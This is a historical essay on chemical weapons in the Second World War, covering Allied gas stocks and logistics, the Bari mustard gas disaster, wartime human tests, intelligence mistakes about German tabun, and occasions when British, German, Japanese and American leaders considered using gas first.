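Keeping up gas attacks after the first blow would have been harder. Chemical planners reckoned that the supplies in Britain would support 14 days of air operations, though another American headquarters estimated 21. Air planners thought it would take 45 days to bring over a new stock of the main gas bomb. On these figures, the bombers would have run out of gas bombs 24 to 31 days before the next large delivery. The heads of the Chemical Warfare Service were confident that aircraft and fast ships could fill the gap, but they never had to try.

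The British Chiefs of Staff described a much larger capability in July 1944, when Churchill asked them to study using gas first. They told him that all the British and American long-range bombers in Britain, striking together, could attack 20 German cities with phosgene or 60 with mustard gas. Schmidt doubts that the Allies could have done this. He suggests that the Chiefs, under pressure from Churchill to confirm that gas was workable, may have overstated their readiness while advising against using it. His explanation of their motives is conjecture, but the American supply estimates support his doubts about the capability.

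### Weapons, troops and masks

The American stock in Europe kept growing until the end of the war. In April 1945 it included about 356,000 filled bombs, which held 16,785 long tons of agent. The ground forces' artillery had nearly a million gas shells when the war in Europe ended, but each held so little agent that together they contained only about 2,150 long tons. Mortar shells and agent still in drums and tanks brought the total in the theatre to about 27,000 long tons, roughly a fifth of what the United States had made.

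Nearly every American soldier had some gas training, and most chemical officers had short courses ready to give at almost no notice. But the specialists were busy with other work. The army had designed its chemical mortar to fire gas and smoke, but added high explosive so that the mortar battalions would be useful in a war without gas. Infantry commanders came to rely on these battalions, which stayed at the front while the divisions around them changed. As late as December 1944, the 12th Army Group, the main American ground command in north-western Europe, had only four of them.

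By 1944 most theatres had detailed gas plans, some with target areas already chosen, but Kleber and Birdsell found that these plans almost never reached the chemical officers in the field, who would have had to carry them out.

The Allies were better prepared to protect people from gas. Britain distributed more than 30 million respirators to its population before the war. American forces had plenty of masks after their first year of fighting and reasonable supplies of protective clothing by late 1943, though equipment for cleaning contaminated ground and vehicles was still scarce by the standards of the time.

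The foreword to Brophy, Miles and Cochrane's *The Chemical Warfare Service* (1988), another volume of the official history, says the army prepared well enough to discourage the enemy from using gas. The army's masks and clothing support this claim better than its weapons do. A captured German general told the Americans that their protective equipment was far superior to Germany's.

This protection was hard to maintain while nobody was using gas. In 1943 chemical officers in Britain asked for about 179,000 long tons of extra supplies for the invasion, including smoke equipment and materials for protection and decontamination. Washington withdrew the requests for review, then approved only 40 per cent of the quantities. *Theater Supply*, a part of the official history available on ibiblio, reports that troops advancing in Normandy threw away their masks, partly because the bulge made a target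 for snipers, and that some stopped wearing protective clothing. The First US Army still insisted on keeping up its protection because the Germans might yet use gas.

### The shortfall in the Pacific

The Allies were least ready to use gas in the Pacific, although the costly battles there made American leaders consider it most seriously. Kleber and Birdsell judge that the stocks in the Central Pacific were enough to attack an area the size of Iwo Jima. In the Southwest Pacific, stocks would have lasted five days of operations.

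The gap was still large in the last weeks of the war. In July 1945 American planners wanted 1,139,000 chemical bombs for the first month of a gas war against Japan. They had 248,000 in the area, enough for less than a week at the planned rate.

The European stock could not have made up the shortfall. After Germany surrendered, the Chemical Warfare Service inspected its bombs in Europe, destroyed those that were leaking or badly corroded, and prepared the rest for shipment. Even if all 356,000 bombs had been usable and none had yet reached the Pacific, sending them all would have raised the total there to about 604,000, or 53 per cent of what the planners wanted for the first month. This comparison is rough because it ignores the size of the bombs.

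The United States had made more than enough agent for the sixty days of retaliation planned for Kyushu, but it was hard to get weapons to the area and keep them usable. Distances were enormous, ships were scarce, and equipment deteriorated quickly in the tropics. War Department policy also restricted the build-up of reserves in the area, so the shortage there was partly a matter of priorities. In July 1944, the British Chiefs of Staff had similarly judged Allied stocks in the Far East too small for a gas campaign at the same time as one in Europe, and protection inadequate for tropical conditions.

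A country could therefore have the world's largest known stock of gas and still not be ready to use it against a particular enemy. Someone who knew only the production figures would have badly overestimated what the United States could do in its first month of gas warfare in the Pacific.

### The disaster at Bari

Moving gas closer to the front was itself dangerous. Allied intelligence officers feared that the Germans would use gas against the 1943 landings on the Italian mainland, so the Allies began shipping in gas weapons for retaliation. Kleber and Birdsell judge that the shipments began too soon.

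One of the ships, the *John Harvey*, was in the harbour of Bari in southern Italy on 2 December 1943 with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Each held 60 to 70 pounds of agent, for a total of 60 to 70 short tons. German aircraft raided the harbour that day and sank the ship. Mustard gas leaked from damaged bombs and mixed with the oil on the water, where sailors were swimming to escape their burning or sinking ships.

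Neither the rescuers nor the doctors knew about the gas. Mustard gas takes hours to produce symptoms, and survivors arrived at hospital with the oily mixture still on their skin and clothes, where it injured the people treating them. The destroyer *Bistera*, undamaged in the raid, picked up 30 men from the water, and by the next day gas from their clothing had blinded its officers and crew. A cloud of vapour also drifted over the town.

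Secrecy made the injuries worse. At first the American command did not tell the hospitals that they were treating mustard gas injuries, because it did not want Germany to learn that the Americans had brought the gas to Europe. Care improved after the command admitted the cause and Stewart Alexander, an army doctor who knew a great deal about mustard gas, came to help.

The Institute of Medicine reports more than 600 gas casualties from the harbour, of whom 83 died. A US Navy report quoted by Paperless Archives, a seller of historical documents, gives 628 casualties and 69 deaths. The death counts may differ because it was hard to separate the effects of gas from those of blast, burns and cold water. The number of civilian deaths is much less certain, and the Institute repeats a figure of nearly 1,000 from a popular history. It also calls the victims at Bari the war's only combat casualties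 from mustard gas, although there were also some in China.

### Tests on American servicemen

The United States exposed about 60,000 people to blistering agents in wartime tests, according to an internal history of the programme written in 1946. The harm varied widely. In the most common tests, researchers put a drop of agent on a man's arm to try out an ointment or treatment. Instructors in basic training also raised single blisters on recruits to teach them to respect the gas.

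Other tests were much more severe. To find out how long protective clothing would last in the tropics, researchers ran what they called "man-break" tests, in which men in masks and treated suits spent one to four hours in chambers of mustard gas kept at 90 degrees Fahrenheit (32 degrees Celsius). The men then wore the suits for another 4 to 24 hours. They went back every day or every other day until their skin turned moderately to intensely red, which showed that the gas was getting through.

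The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington kept records of nearly 2,500 men who took part in its chamber tests, but the total for all sites is unknown. In one series of tests there, most of the men wore ordinary uniforms with only a strip of protective material, and 13 of 24 suffered severe burns to the scrotum. Some of the injuries took a month to heal. About 1,000 more servicemen took part in outdoor trials, where they crossed contaminated ground or took samples from it. In some trials they had no protective clothing, and not all had masks.

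Gas production also injured people. At Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, one of four American production sites, doctors recorded more than 1,000 cases of mustard poisoning in two years, including one death. Slow leaks caused nearly four-fifths of the cases. The Chemical Warfare Service had the worst safety record in the War Department in both 1942 and 1943, though its record improved greatly afterwards.

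Britain, Canada, Australia and the Soviet Union also tested gas on people. British officials had banned experiments in which people breathed toxic substances, but lifted the ban when war broke out in 1939. Most of the American research was meant to improve protection or treatment, so an army that expected only to retaliate needed it as much as one that planned to attack first.

The US military did not monitor the later health of the men in its gas tests. It had reason to expect lasting damage, because Harry Gilchrist, an army doctor, had published evidence in 1928 that mustard gas caused chronic bronchitis, asthma and emphysema. The army left his findings out of its 1941 manual on treating gas casualties. When the Institute of Medicine investigated the tests in the early 1990s, many military offices would still release records only in response to formal Freedom of Information Act requests.

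## What did each side believe about the other's gas weapons?

None of the warring governments knew how much gas its enemies had or how soon they could use it. Each government relied on rumours, prisoners, captured equipment and guesses about what a country with a good chemical industry would have done. The most serious mistakes concerned nerve agents. Britain and the United States had none and did not know that Germany did, while many of the Germans involved with gas assumed that the Allies had them too.

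### The conference of 15 May 1943

The main evidence for Hitler's view of tabun is the testimony of Otto Ambros, the IG Farben manager responsible for the Dyhernfurth factory. In May 1943, a few months after the German defeat at Stalingrad, the Armaments Ministry summoned Ambros to Berlin, and he then flew to a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, also attended, as did an official named Schieber, officers of the General Staff and the heads of several industrial committees.

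Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. Speer and Schieber described the military situation. Ambros then presented a table comparing the General Staff's requirements for each gas with production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed because Germany had met less than half of the requirement for most types. He asked what the other side was doing.

Ambros replied that countries with better supplies of raw materials could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this, but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he immediately disagreed. He said he had good reason to think that foreign countries knew of tabun, because it was published as early as 1902. He also said that sarin appeared in patents, and that if Germany used these gases, other countries could very soon copy them and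 make far more.

Hitler was right and Ambros wrong about Germany's monopoly on tabun. But Ambros's forecast did not depend on the Allies already having it. The United States started with much less gas than Germany but made about twice as much during the war. Even a leader who was sure of the monopoly had reason to worry that surprise would bring only one success before a long gas war against countries with more industry.

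Later accounts make the exchange more dramatic than Ambros did. In HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* (2011), Hitler abruptly leaves the meeting after the reply. Guy Walters, in a *Daily Mail* article that a forum user reposted as *Did Nazi scientist save Allies from Hitler's deadly gas?* (2010), attributes Hitler's disappointment to the news that the Allies might have nerve agents. Ambros testified that Hitler was disappointed earlier in the conversation, by German production. He did not mention a walkout. Participants also discussed the army's proposal to expand tabun production, and Ambros said the expansion was to go ahead, so Hitler does not seem to have decided that day that tabun was useless.

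### Did Ambros mislead Hitler?

Ambros had an obvious interest in telling this story. His counsel had promised the Nuernberg Military Tribunal evidence that he had no influence on the building of armaments plants. The defence therefore needed to present him as a technical adviser without power over policy, but it also helped if he had prevented a gas war. Ambros served both aims by describing his advice as purely objective. He said he had given the same advice in August 1944, when supporters of gas warfare approached him through Speer, and that he and Speer had again prevented the use of gas. In a concurring opinion, Judge Hebert wrote that Ambros "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler", though that passage cites no evidence.

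HistoryNet attributes part of the story to Speer's memoirs, but the exchange it prints matches the transcript of Ambros's trial almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that Speer remembered the exchange independently. At his own trial in Nuremberg, Speer gave a different reason for not using gas. According to SIPRI, he testified that sensible army men rejected it because Allied air superiority would have brought catastrophe on unprotected German cities. Allied bombers could have caused that catastrophe with mustard gas, without any nerve agents.

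Walters suggests that the meeting may never have taken place and that Ambros may have been trying to please the court. Ambros seems unlikely to have invented it entirely, since he gave a date and a place and named others as present, including Speer, who was alive and in prison. The exact words are less certain, because Ambros was recalling them more than four years later.

Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College, accepts that the meeting happened but argues that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. As HistoryNet reports, Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. The German patents on it were secret, and Dinan reasons that Ambros, as a member of IG Farben's board, must have known this. He believes that Speer, who opposed gas warfare, brought Ambros along to help him talk Hitler out of it.

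Ambros's own experience also supports Dinan's suspicion. He said that other countries could copy tabun "very shortly", although he knew better than almost anyone how hard it was to make. His own factory had taken about two and a half years to build.

Other evidence suggests that Ambros was honestly mistaken. Dinan searched only for tabun, so he might have missed a paper on a closely related compound that Ambros remembered loosely. Published patents did cover an earlier insecticide of Schrader's from the same family. SIPRI also writes that in 1940 Germany was struggling to build its tabun and sarin factories because it mistakenly believed its enemies already had such weapons. If that is right, Ambros was repeating in 1943 what people around the programme had thought for years.

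Ambros's conduct at the trial also counts against Dinan's theory. If he had tricked Hitler to prevent a gas war, he had good reason to tell the judges. His lawyer even asked whether he had told the advocates of gas that he opposed them. Ambros named them as Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, three of the most senior Nazis, and said he had never spoken to any of them. He may have been afraid to admit to a lie, but the simpler explanation is that he believed most of what he told Hitler, and perhaps sounded surer than he was.

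### Why Germans expected the Allies to have nerve agents

The German chemists had little direct evidence about Allied nerve agents, because the Allies had none. They drew conclusions partly from their own history. They thought the Versailles restrictions had left Germany years behind in gas weapons, which would have made it hard for them to believe that they alone had discovered nerve agents.

The Germans also had a more specific reason to suspect the Soviet Union. Kazan had a long-established school of research into the broad family of compounds that includes nerve agents, based on the work of the chemist A. Ye. Arbuzov. German chemists drew on this work themselves, so they felt that the Soviet Union must have found nerve agents too. This was a reasonable guess about Soviet scientific ability. But Germany had found tabun through a search for insecticides, and a decree had sent the result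 to the army. A country with equally good chemists could have lacked both the search and the decree.

According to a story that SIPRI describes as often quoted, Germans noticed that American publications had stopped mentioning insecticide research, and took this as a sign that the Americans had discovered nerve agents. In fact the United States was concealing its development of DDT, an insecticide that is not a nerve agent. Kirby, in *Nerve Gas* (2006), an article for a US Army journal, tells much the same story about British censorship of pesticide research. Both countries may have kept quiet, or one version may be a garbled copy of the other. The German inference was natural in either case, because Germany had made one of its own insecticide projects secret after it led to nerve agents.

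German examiners also misread captured Allied gas masks. The charcoal in the filters contained unfamiliar additives, which reflected Allied interest in hydrogen cyanide, a fast-acting poison armies had known about for decades. The Germans instead suspected a new class of gas that they had not discovered themselves.

The Germans also feared hydrogen cyanide, with somewhat better reason, since they had captured a Soviet weapon designed for it. In the spring of 1945, an Allied team questioned the staff of the German gas establishment near Munster. The team's report, Mills's *Investigation of Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area, including Raubkammer*, records that Germany made some 8 million filter canisters of a new type to protect against this gas. The team also heard the opinion that the canister was a mistake, because it unbalanced the mask and gave more protection than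 anyone needed.

The same team heard that German specialists had thought gas warfare unlikely until 1943, when growing Allied air superiority made them believe the Allies might start it. Secrecy within the programme probably made such fears harder to correct. The army told its researchers only as much about gas warfare as their work required, and Mills found that all but the most senior knew much less about it than British and American officers of similar rank.

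### What the Allies missed

Allied intelligence often received reports of new German gases with astonishing properties. Analysts rated these reports as unreliable and paid little attention to them. SIPRI describes a certain complacency, along with a curious fixation on one compound, dichloroformoxime, which the Allies thought Germany might have developed for war. (The Germans reportedly told the Japanese that the Soviet Union had developed it.)

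A report could come close to the truth and still be easy to dismiss. For example, the US War Department's *Nerve Gas* (1942), a short item in an intelligence bulletin of 18 June, passed on unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "Nerve Gas" in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service commented that American chemists "do not know of any agent which it is practicable to make" with the properties described, but said it was still investigating because the rumours persisted.

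The name now looks like a clue, though it may have been a coincidence. At least part of the rumour was probably false, because Dyhernfurth had barely started production and there is no good evidence that Germany used tabun in Russia. Even so, the comment shows a weakness in the American reasoning. The chemists judged a report of a new discovery by what they themselves knew how to make, so they were bound to dismiss a genuine German discovery.

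Allied chemists had also come close to nerve agents. Bernard Saunders in Britain made a related compound, DFP, which first appeared in the literature in 1941, according to the review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* (2025). DFP can kill, though it is less potent than the German agents. Kirby reports that the United States studied DFP and similar compounds and concluded that they were useful only for irritating the eyes. Kirby also suggests that the Chemical Warfare Service may have known of German interest in nerve agents as early as 1941, but does not say what the Service knew.

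In 1943 the British may have had a much better source. In a story that appears in several versions, a captured German chemist described tabun to his interrogators, who did not act on it. In Kirby's version, the British interrogated a German chemist with first-hand knowledge of sarin. Kirby does not name the man or quote an interrogation report, and cites only a general online history of nerve agents for the passage. The interrogation may well have taken place, but we don't know for certain which gas the chemist described or how much detail he gave. The story is compatible with SIPRI's account, in which the Allies had plenty of reports but no confirmed intelligence.

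Confirmation came in April 1945, when Allied troops captured the first tabun weapons. They were unlikely to find any earlier, because Germany's policy was to keep gas weapons within its own borders. SIPRI says this was a precaution against local commanders using gas without permission, but it also meant that the Allies could advance across North Africa, Italy and France without finding a tabun shell. Until then the Allies had clues, as governments looking for secret AI projects might, but no physical evidence to check them against.

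Even after capturing tabun, many Allied experts thought little of it at first. They recognised the importance of nerve agents only after discovering the German work on sarin. The Chemical Warfare Service tested captured tabun for possible use in retaliation against Japan and, Kirby reports, judged it good for harassing an enemy but unsuitable for retaliation. If experts like these had seen an accurate intelligence report in 1943, some might have believed it and still underrated the gas.

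### Too many tons of the older gases

For the gases that everyone knew about, SIPRI finds that wartime estimates of enemy stockpiles were generally much higher than the real figures. German intelligence thought that Soviet factories were making at least 8,000 tons of agent a month. At that rate, they would have matched Germany's output for the whole war in about nine months. No reliable Soviet figure exists, so nobody can say how wrong the estimate was.

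Germany's ally Japan took a very different view of the Red Army, judging in 1938 that Soviet forces in the Far East were poorly trained and disciplined in gas warfare. The German estimate concerned production, but German intelligence also believed that the Red Army was training its troops intensively. The Germans had a particular reason to be nervous, because the rubber in their masks hardened in extreme cold and no longer sealed against the face.

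The Americans in turn overestimated Japan. As late as July 1945 they thought it could start large-scale gas warfare, although it had made comparatively little agent, had sent most of its gas supplies to China and had almost stopped production. In December 1943 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff responded to reports of Germany's new V-1 and V-2 missiles by ordering preparations against gas or germ warheads, which Germany had decided not to develop.

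The Japanese swung between great fear that the Americans would use gas and surprising confidence that they would not. One senior officer told interrogators after the war that "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare". SIPRI thinks the Japanese probably inferred this because the United States had not retaliated for Japan's gas attacks in China, despite President Roosevelt's explicit warnings. They could not have learned American intentions by counting shells and bombs.

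### What a secret weapon can deter

Tabun could not deter the Allies because Germany kept it secret, and deterrence depends on what the enemy expects. A British or American leader thinking of using gas first had to weigh the likely gains against the damage from a German reply, which he could estimate only from weapons he knew about or suspected. Germany's 12,000 tons of tabun could have made that reply far worse than he expected. When the British Chiefs of Staff studied first use in July 1944, they advised against it without knowing about the most dangerous weapon Germany could have used in return.

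Germany could have made tabun a deterrent by revealing it, but that would have given up surprise and encouraged the Allies to copy it. It came closest in 1942, after Churchill warned that Britain would retaliate for any use of gas against the Soviet Union. The Germans boasted in reply that their industry was "infinitely better equipped" for gas war than Britain's, which was too vague to reveal to London that a new kind of gas existed.

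Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents had the opposite effect. An official who believed this would expect retaliation with them, and would have the same reason for caution as if they existed. The Allies gained whatever protection this belief provided without making nerve agents, or even knowing that they needed them.

It is harder to say how much Germany's false belief that the Allies had nerve agents added to the deterrent effect of the weapons they did have. The Allies had enough bombers and mustard gas to make German leaders fear for their cities. The false belief would have mattered most to someone who accepted that danger but hoped tabun would still give Germany a decisive advantage. Hitler's remark about a monopoly suggests he was at least open to that idea.

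Most of the mistakes therefore encouraged caution. Overestimates of enemy stocks made retaliation look worse to both sides, and SIPRI thinks they strengthened the threats that Churchill and Roosevelt made in public. Allied ignorance of tabun was the exception, because it made first use look safer to the Allies than it was. This pattern was accidental, and a few accurate reports could have changed it.

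### If either side had known the truth

We can only guess what Hitler would have done if German intelligence had established in 1943 that no Allied country had a nerve agent. The advocates of gas would have had a stronger case, and Ambros could not have told Hitler that tabun was known abroad. But Hitler already believed Germany had a monopoly when he came to the conference, and he had not used tabun in the first year of production. The stock was still fairly small then, so his restraint is only weak evidence of what he would have done with a larger one.

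The Normandy landings of June 1944 would have been a more serious test. According to a US Army medical textbook quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), German nerve agent attacks would have been "devastating and might have altered the outcome" of the war. This is plausible for tabun in the first days of a landing, though Germany had almost no sarin. A longer gas war would have favoured Germany less. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, a scientific review, credits Germany with newer agents but the Allies with a larger total stock. The Allies also controlled the air and had plans to send hundreds of bombers with gas in reply. If Germany had been certain that only it had nerve agents, it would probably have been somewhat more likely to use gas first, but its cities would still have been exposed to retaliation.

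If the British had learned of tabun from a prisoner in 1943 and believed him, they would have had about a year to prepare for Normandy. They could have looked for ways to detect the gas, and told army doctors about its effects and about atropine, the drug that saved a prisoner at Dyhernfurth. They could also have tried to bomb the factory. They probably could not have made their own tabun in time, because even a plant built twice as fast as Germany's would not have started production until the autumn of 1944.

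If the Allies had known about tabun, they would also have had a stronger case against using gas first in 1944. But knowing about it might well have started a race to produce nerve agents during the war. The United States could then have had its own by the summer of 1945, when Germany could no longer retaliate and some American leaders were considering using gas against Japan.

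## When did governments come close to using gas?

Several wartime leaders wanted to use gas first, and historians disagree about how close any of them came. In *Holding Their Breath* (2023), a study of Britain, Canada and the United States, Dorsey argues that all three came close. Schmidt argues that poor preparation would not have stopped the Allies from using gas if the military situation had required it. SIPRI concludes that only the United States came anywhere near a considered decision to start a gas war.

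Part of the disagreement is about what counts as close. A politician who informally urges a colleague to use gas is much further from using it than a commander who has loaded aircraft and permission to send them. Most of the wartime proposals went no further than a conversation or a staff study.

### A German landing in Britain, 1940

Before France fell, British officers had begun to question the policy of using gas only in retaliation. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, officers at a staff meeting in April 1940 warned that the policy might not last "when the gloves are really off". On 15 June General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, urged in a memorandum that Britain use gas against a German landing even if Germany had not used it first.

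Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* describes a draft directive of 24 June to the RAF commander in Northern Ireland that provided for gas attacks on German invaders and any members of the Irish Republican Army supporting them. In England, the plan was for aircraft to spray mustard gas on the beaches. Cherrett (2025), in *C-in-C Home Defence replaced*, notes that General Alan Brooke, who took command of the home forces on 20 July, also intended to use mustard gas.

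On 28 September Churchill wrote "We should never begin" in a minute to the Air Staff and others about retaliating against German civilians. The instruction is therefore weak evidence that he had ruled out using gas first against soldiers on an English beach.

Britain never used the plan because Germany did not invade. SIPRI thinks Britain would probably have had enough mustard gas to use against the first wave of an invasion, and that neither of the main objections, offending neutral countries and provoking German retaliation, would have been compelling. In its view, neutral countries would largely have forgiven a nation in mortal danger, and German retaliation would have had to fall on places full of civilians, which might have brought the United States into the war. Germany had four times as many bombers as Britain, but British civilians had far better protection against gas.

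General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German army's chemical troops, wrote after the war that the planners had to allow for gas attacks on the approaching boats and for contaminated ground behind the beaches. But in January 1941 the British Chiefs of Staff, Dill among them, reported that defences against gas were fairly good but preparations for retaliation were not. Britain might have managed a first gas attack on the beaches and then struggled to fight the gas war that followed.

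The evidence for the 1940 proposals is good, but nobody can know whether the cabinet would have approved them with German troops ashore. Still, this seems the European case most likely to have ended in first use, because the decision depended on a single event outside British control, a German landing.

The Soviet Union faced an actual invasion a year later. Ochsner recalled that the Germans expected the Soviets to use gas in the autumn of 1941 and again in the summer of 1942. SIPRI found no information on whether Soviet leaders considered using it. Colonel V. V. Pozdnyakov, a Soviet chemical officer whom the Germans captured in 1942, later wrote that the invaders had overrun the forward stores, that gas discipline in the army had broken down, and that German retaliation would have made the disorder worse.

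### German options in Normandy

By June 1944 the positions were reversed, and Germany was defending beaches against a landing. Ochsner thought gas had good prospects there. It could have closed whole sectors of the coast until the Allies decontaminated them, and the decontamination equipment would have taken up space on ships carrying fighting troops.

Some Allied generals agreed. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the landings, wrote in his memoirs that even a light sprinkling of mustard gas on Omaha Beach would have made the Americans lose their foothold. In 1946 the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service guessed that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. He had spent the war arguing that gas was important, so his estimate may be too high.

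It is much less clear that anyone in authority proposed using gas. SIPRI mentions reports that the Germans issued orders to use gas in Normandy and then countermanded them "for a variety of reasons", and a similar story about the landing at Salerno in Italy in 1943. It gives no names, dates or texts of orders for either. SIPRI's view is that the threat to German cities deterred Germany, and the Allies had planned two large retaliatory raids. That would explain a German leader's refusal, but there is no good record of a leader being asked.

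In France, neither army used even irritant gases against the other, though some irritant shells worked well against tanks. American troops were reportedly willing to throw irritant grenades at French civilians but not at German soldiers, who might have retaliated with something worse.

### Churchill's minute of July 1944

About a week after the landings, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. British officials had discussed gassing the launch sites before the first bomb fell. Commanders rejected the idea, partly because it would have diverted aircraft from the fighting in France. General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, was firmly against it.

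Churchill considered using gas on a larger scale. On 6 July he sent a minute to General Ismay, his chief military assistant, asking for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using poison gas would benefit Britain. The historian Barton Bernstein quotes much of the minute in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). Churchill wanted to be able to drench the cities of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, with gas so that most of the people there would need constant medical attention. He dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. But he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year.

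*Churchill's 'N'* (2006) reproduces the end of the minute, where Churchill wrote that it might be weeks or months before he asked for a gas attack. He added that he would have to "square Uncle Joe and the President", meaning Stalin and Roosevelt, but told the planners to ignore that for now.

The job went to the Joint Planning Staff, who worked for the Chiefs of Staff. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (Lewis, 2013) reports that their paper of 26 July left out morality and concluded on military grounds that starting a gas war would be counterproductive. Gas would divert bombers from more effective attacks on German industry and cities, and it would not decide the war. Germany would probably retaliate against England, perhaps against other parts of Europe, and possibly against Allied prisoners.

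Churchill grudgingly gave way on 29 July, writing that he was "not at all convinced" but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He wanted the question raised again if things got worse. Lewis points out that it was the military who had stopped him, since the clergy had no part in the report.

The evidence here is the best for any European case, because the minutes and the report survive with their dates. NZPA-AAP's *‘Churchill considered using poison gas’* reports that Reginald Jones, a wartime intelligence officer, also recalled a 1944 meeting of a War Cabinet committee at which Churchill considered gas. It is less clear that Britain came close to using it. Churchill was eager, but he needed the support of his military advisers and two allies, and he lost the argument with the advisers before he had approached the allies.

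The planners also looked at anthrax, a bacterial disease, under the code name "N". They were more encouraging about it than about gas, and thought large-scale use might have a major effect on the war. But Britain depended on American production and would not have enough until well into 1945. Bernstein suggests that ample supplies might have tempted Churchill. The lack of a finished weapon ruled out anthrax, unlike gas, before anyone had to rely on restraint.

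### Ley, Goebbels and Bormann

In Germany the pressure to use gas came more from politicians than from soldiers. Albert Speer testified at Nuremberg that its advocates in the autumn of 1944 were "always the same three", Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann. By then Germany had a large stock of tabun. Control of gas warfare had passed that summer from Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces' high command, to Karl Brandt, an SS general who had been Hitler's doctor. SIPRI suggests that this shift from the army to the Nazi Party may have made the use of gas more likely.

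In his memoirs, Speer describes how the proposal reached Hitler. Ley, who had trained as a chemist, told Speer on a train journey that Hitler had to use the new gas now. Goebbels questioned some of Speer's associates in the chemical industry about the gas and then pressed Hitler to use it. At a military conference, Hitler hinted that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and speculated that Britain and the United States would tolerate its use in the east because they also wanted to stop the Russians. None of the generals spoke in favor, and Hitler dropped the subject.

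If that account is accurate, this is the closest Hitler is known to have come to deciding to use gas, and silence was enough to prevent it. But the account depends heavily on Speer, who wanted the judges, and later his readers, to see him as more sensible than the men around him. Otto Ambros named the same three advocates at his own trial, but he testified after Speer and could have taken the names from him. Speer also said that he diverted raw materials from the gas factories. Output did fall towards the end of 1944, but shortages would have reduced it anyway.

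The Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945 revived the idea of using gas. Goebbels demanded that Germany use nerve agents against the British in revenge, though it is unclear how he thought Germany could deliver them. There is also some evidence that Hitler authorised the use of gas in the last months of the war, though nobody carried out any such order. SIPRI calls this evidence appreciable but inconclusive, and other writers maintain that he refused to the end.

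### The Pacific before Germany's surrender

The Japanese Army General Staff also sought permission to start gas warfare against the Americans, during the 1944 battle for the Mariana Islands, which both the army and the navy expected to be decisive. General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. Japanese forces could not have sustained a gas war by then, and American bases in the Marianas would soon put Japan's cities within reach of bombers.

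The first serious American push to use gas came after the battle of Tarawa in November 1943, where American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days. Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas. He argued that the United States had an overwhelming advantage and that Japan, without control of the air, could not retaliate. Major General Thomas Handy of the army's Operations Division turned him down because he feared that using gas in the Pacific would give Germany an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France.

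According to one account, the US Navy planned to shell Iwo Jima with gas before the Marines invaded in February 1945, and to land troops once the contamination had cleared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Admiral Nimitz, the theatre commander, reportedly approved the plan, but President Roosevelt rejected it. SIPRI repeats the story but warns that other work casts strong doubt on it.

There are good reasons for doubt. Admiral King, the navy's representative on the Joint Chiefs, held that no gas was as effective as high explosive. Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare would violate every Christian ethic he knew of. Both men seem unlikely to have approved the plan. Japanese officers said after the war that mustard gas would have greatly reduced American losses on the island, but that is not evidence that anyone planned to use it.

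General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on the next island, Okinawa. He later said it would have driven the inhabitants to a remote part of the island and kept the Japanese troops in their masks for about a week, leaving them too weak to resist a landing. According to Marshall, the British stopped the plan because they feared Germany would respond by gassing England. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told interrogators that Germany would have done so. But American Heritage notes that there is no record of Marshall raising the matter with Roosevelt. The evidence for the Okinawa proposal therefore comes mainly from Marshall's memory, and the proposal may never have gone beyond a few conversations.

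### The choice the American chiefs let pass

Roosevelt, the most powerful opponent of gas, died in April 1945, and Germany's surrender in May removed the British objection. General Joseph Stilwell soon recommended gas for the invasion of Japan. On 29 May Marshall met Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and suggested using an older gas, possibly mustard, on the last pockets of resistance to "drench them and sicken them". He said it was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. At the same meeting he was reluctant to use the atomic bomb on civilians.

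SIPRI's 1971 volume says that such recommendations came up only in informal exchanges and never in the highest councils of war. Bernstein's account of the meeting with Stimson, which draws on a document the government declassified later, shows that the proposal had at least reached a member of the cabinet.

Marshall had allies in General Douglas MacArthur, who saw no reason not to use gas of any kind against Japan at once, and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, who wanted to reconsider the policy. Bernstein suggests in *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader, that the generals worried little about practical difficulties because they meant to drop the gas from aircraft well before their own troops attacked.

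In early June the Operations Division wrote a paper for Marshall in favour of using gas. The division argued that gas would save American lives and that an education programme could persuade the public to accept it. It acknowledged that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but only to a limited extent. It also conceded that first use would weaken the moral restraint on gas, but thought this made no practical difference because a future enemy would use chemical and germ weapons against the United States on the first day of a war anyway.

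Opinion polls gave the paper limited support. In September 1944, 23 per cent of Americans favoured gas attacks on Japanese cities. In June 1945, 40 per cent favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. The rise may partly reflect the wording, because the second question mentioned reducing casualties and the first, as SIPRI reports it, mentioned no benefit.

Preparing to retaliate against a gas attack gave some American planners an argument for using gas first. Making up the shortage of gas weapons for retaliation in the Pacific would take about 48 shiploads, and these planners asked why the United States should use so much shipping to prepare for an attack that might never come. They also asked why, if the weapons were going there anyway, the United States should wait for Japan to use gas.

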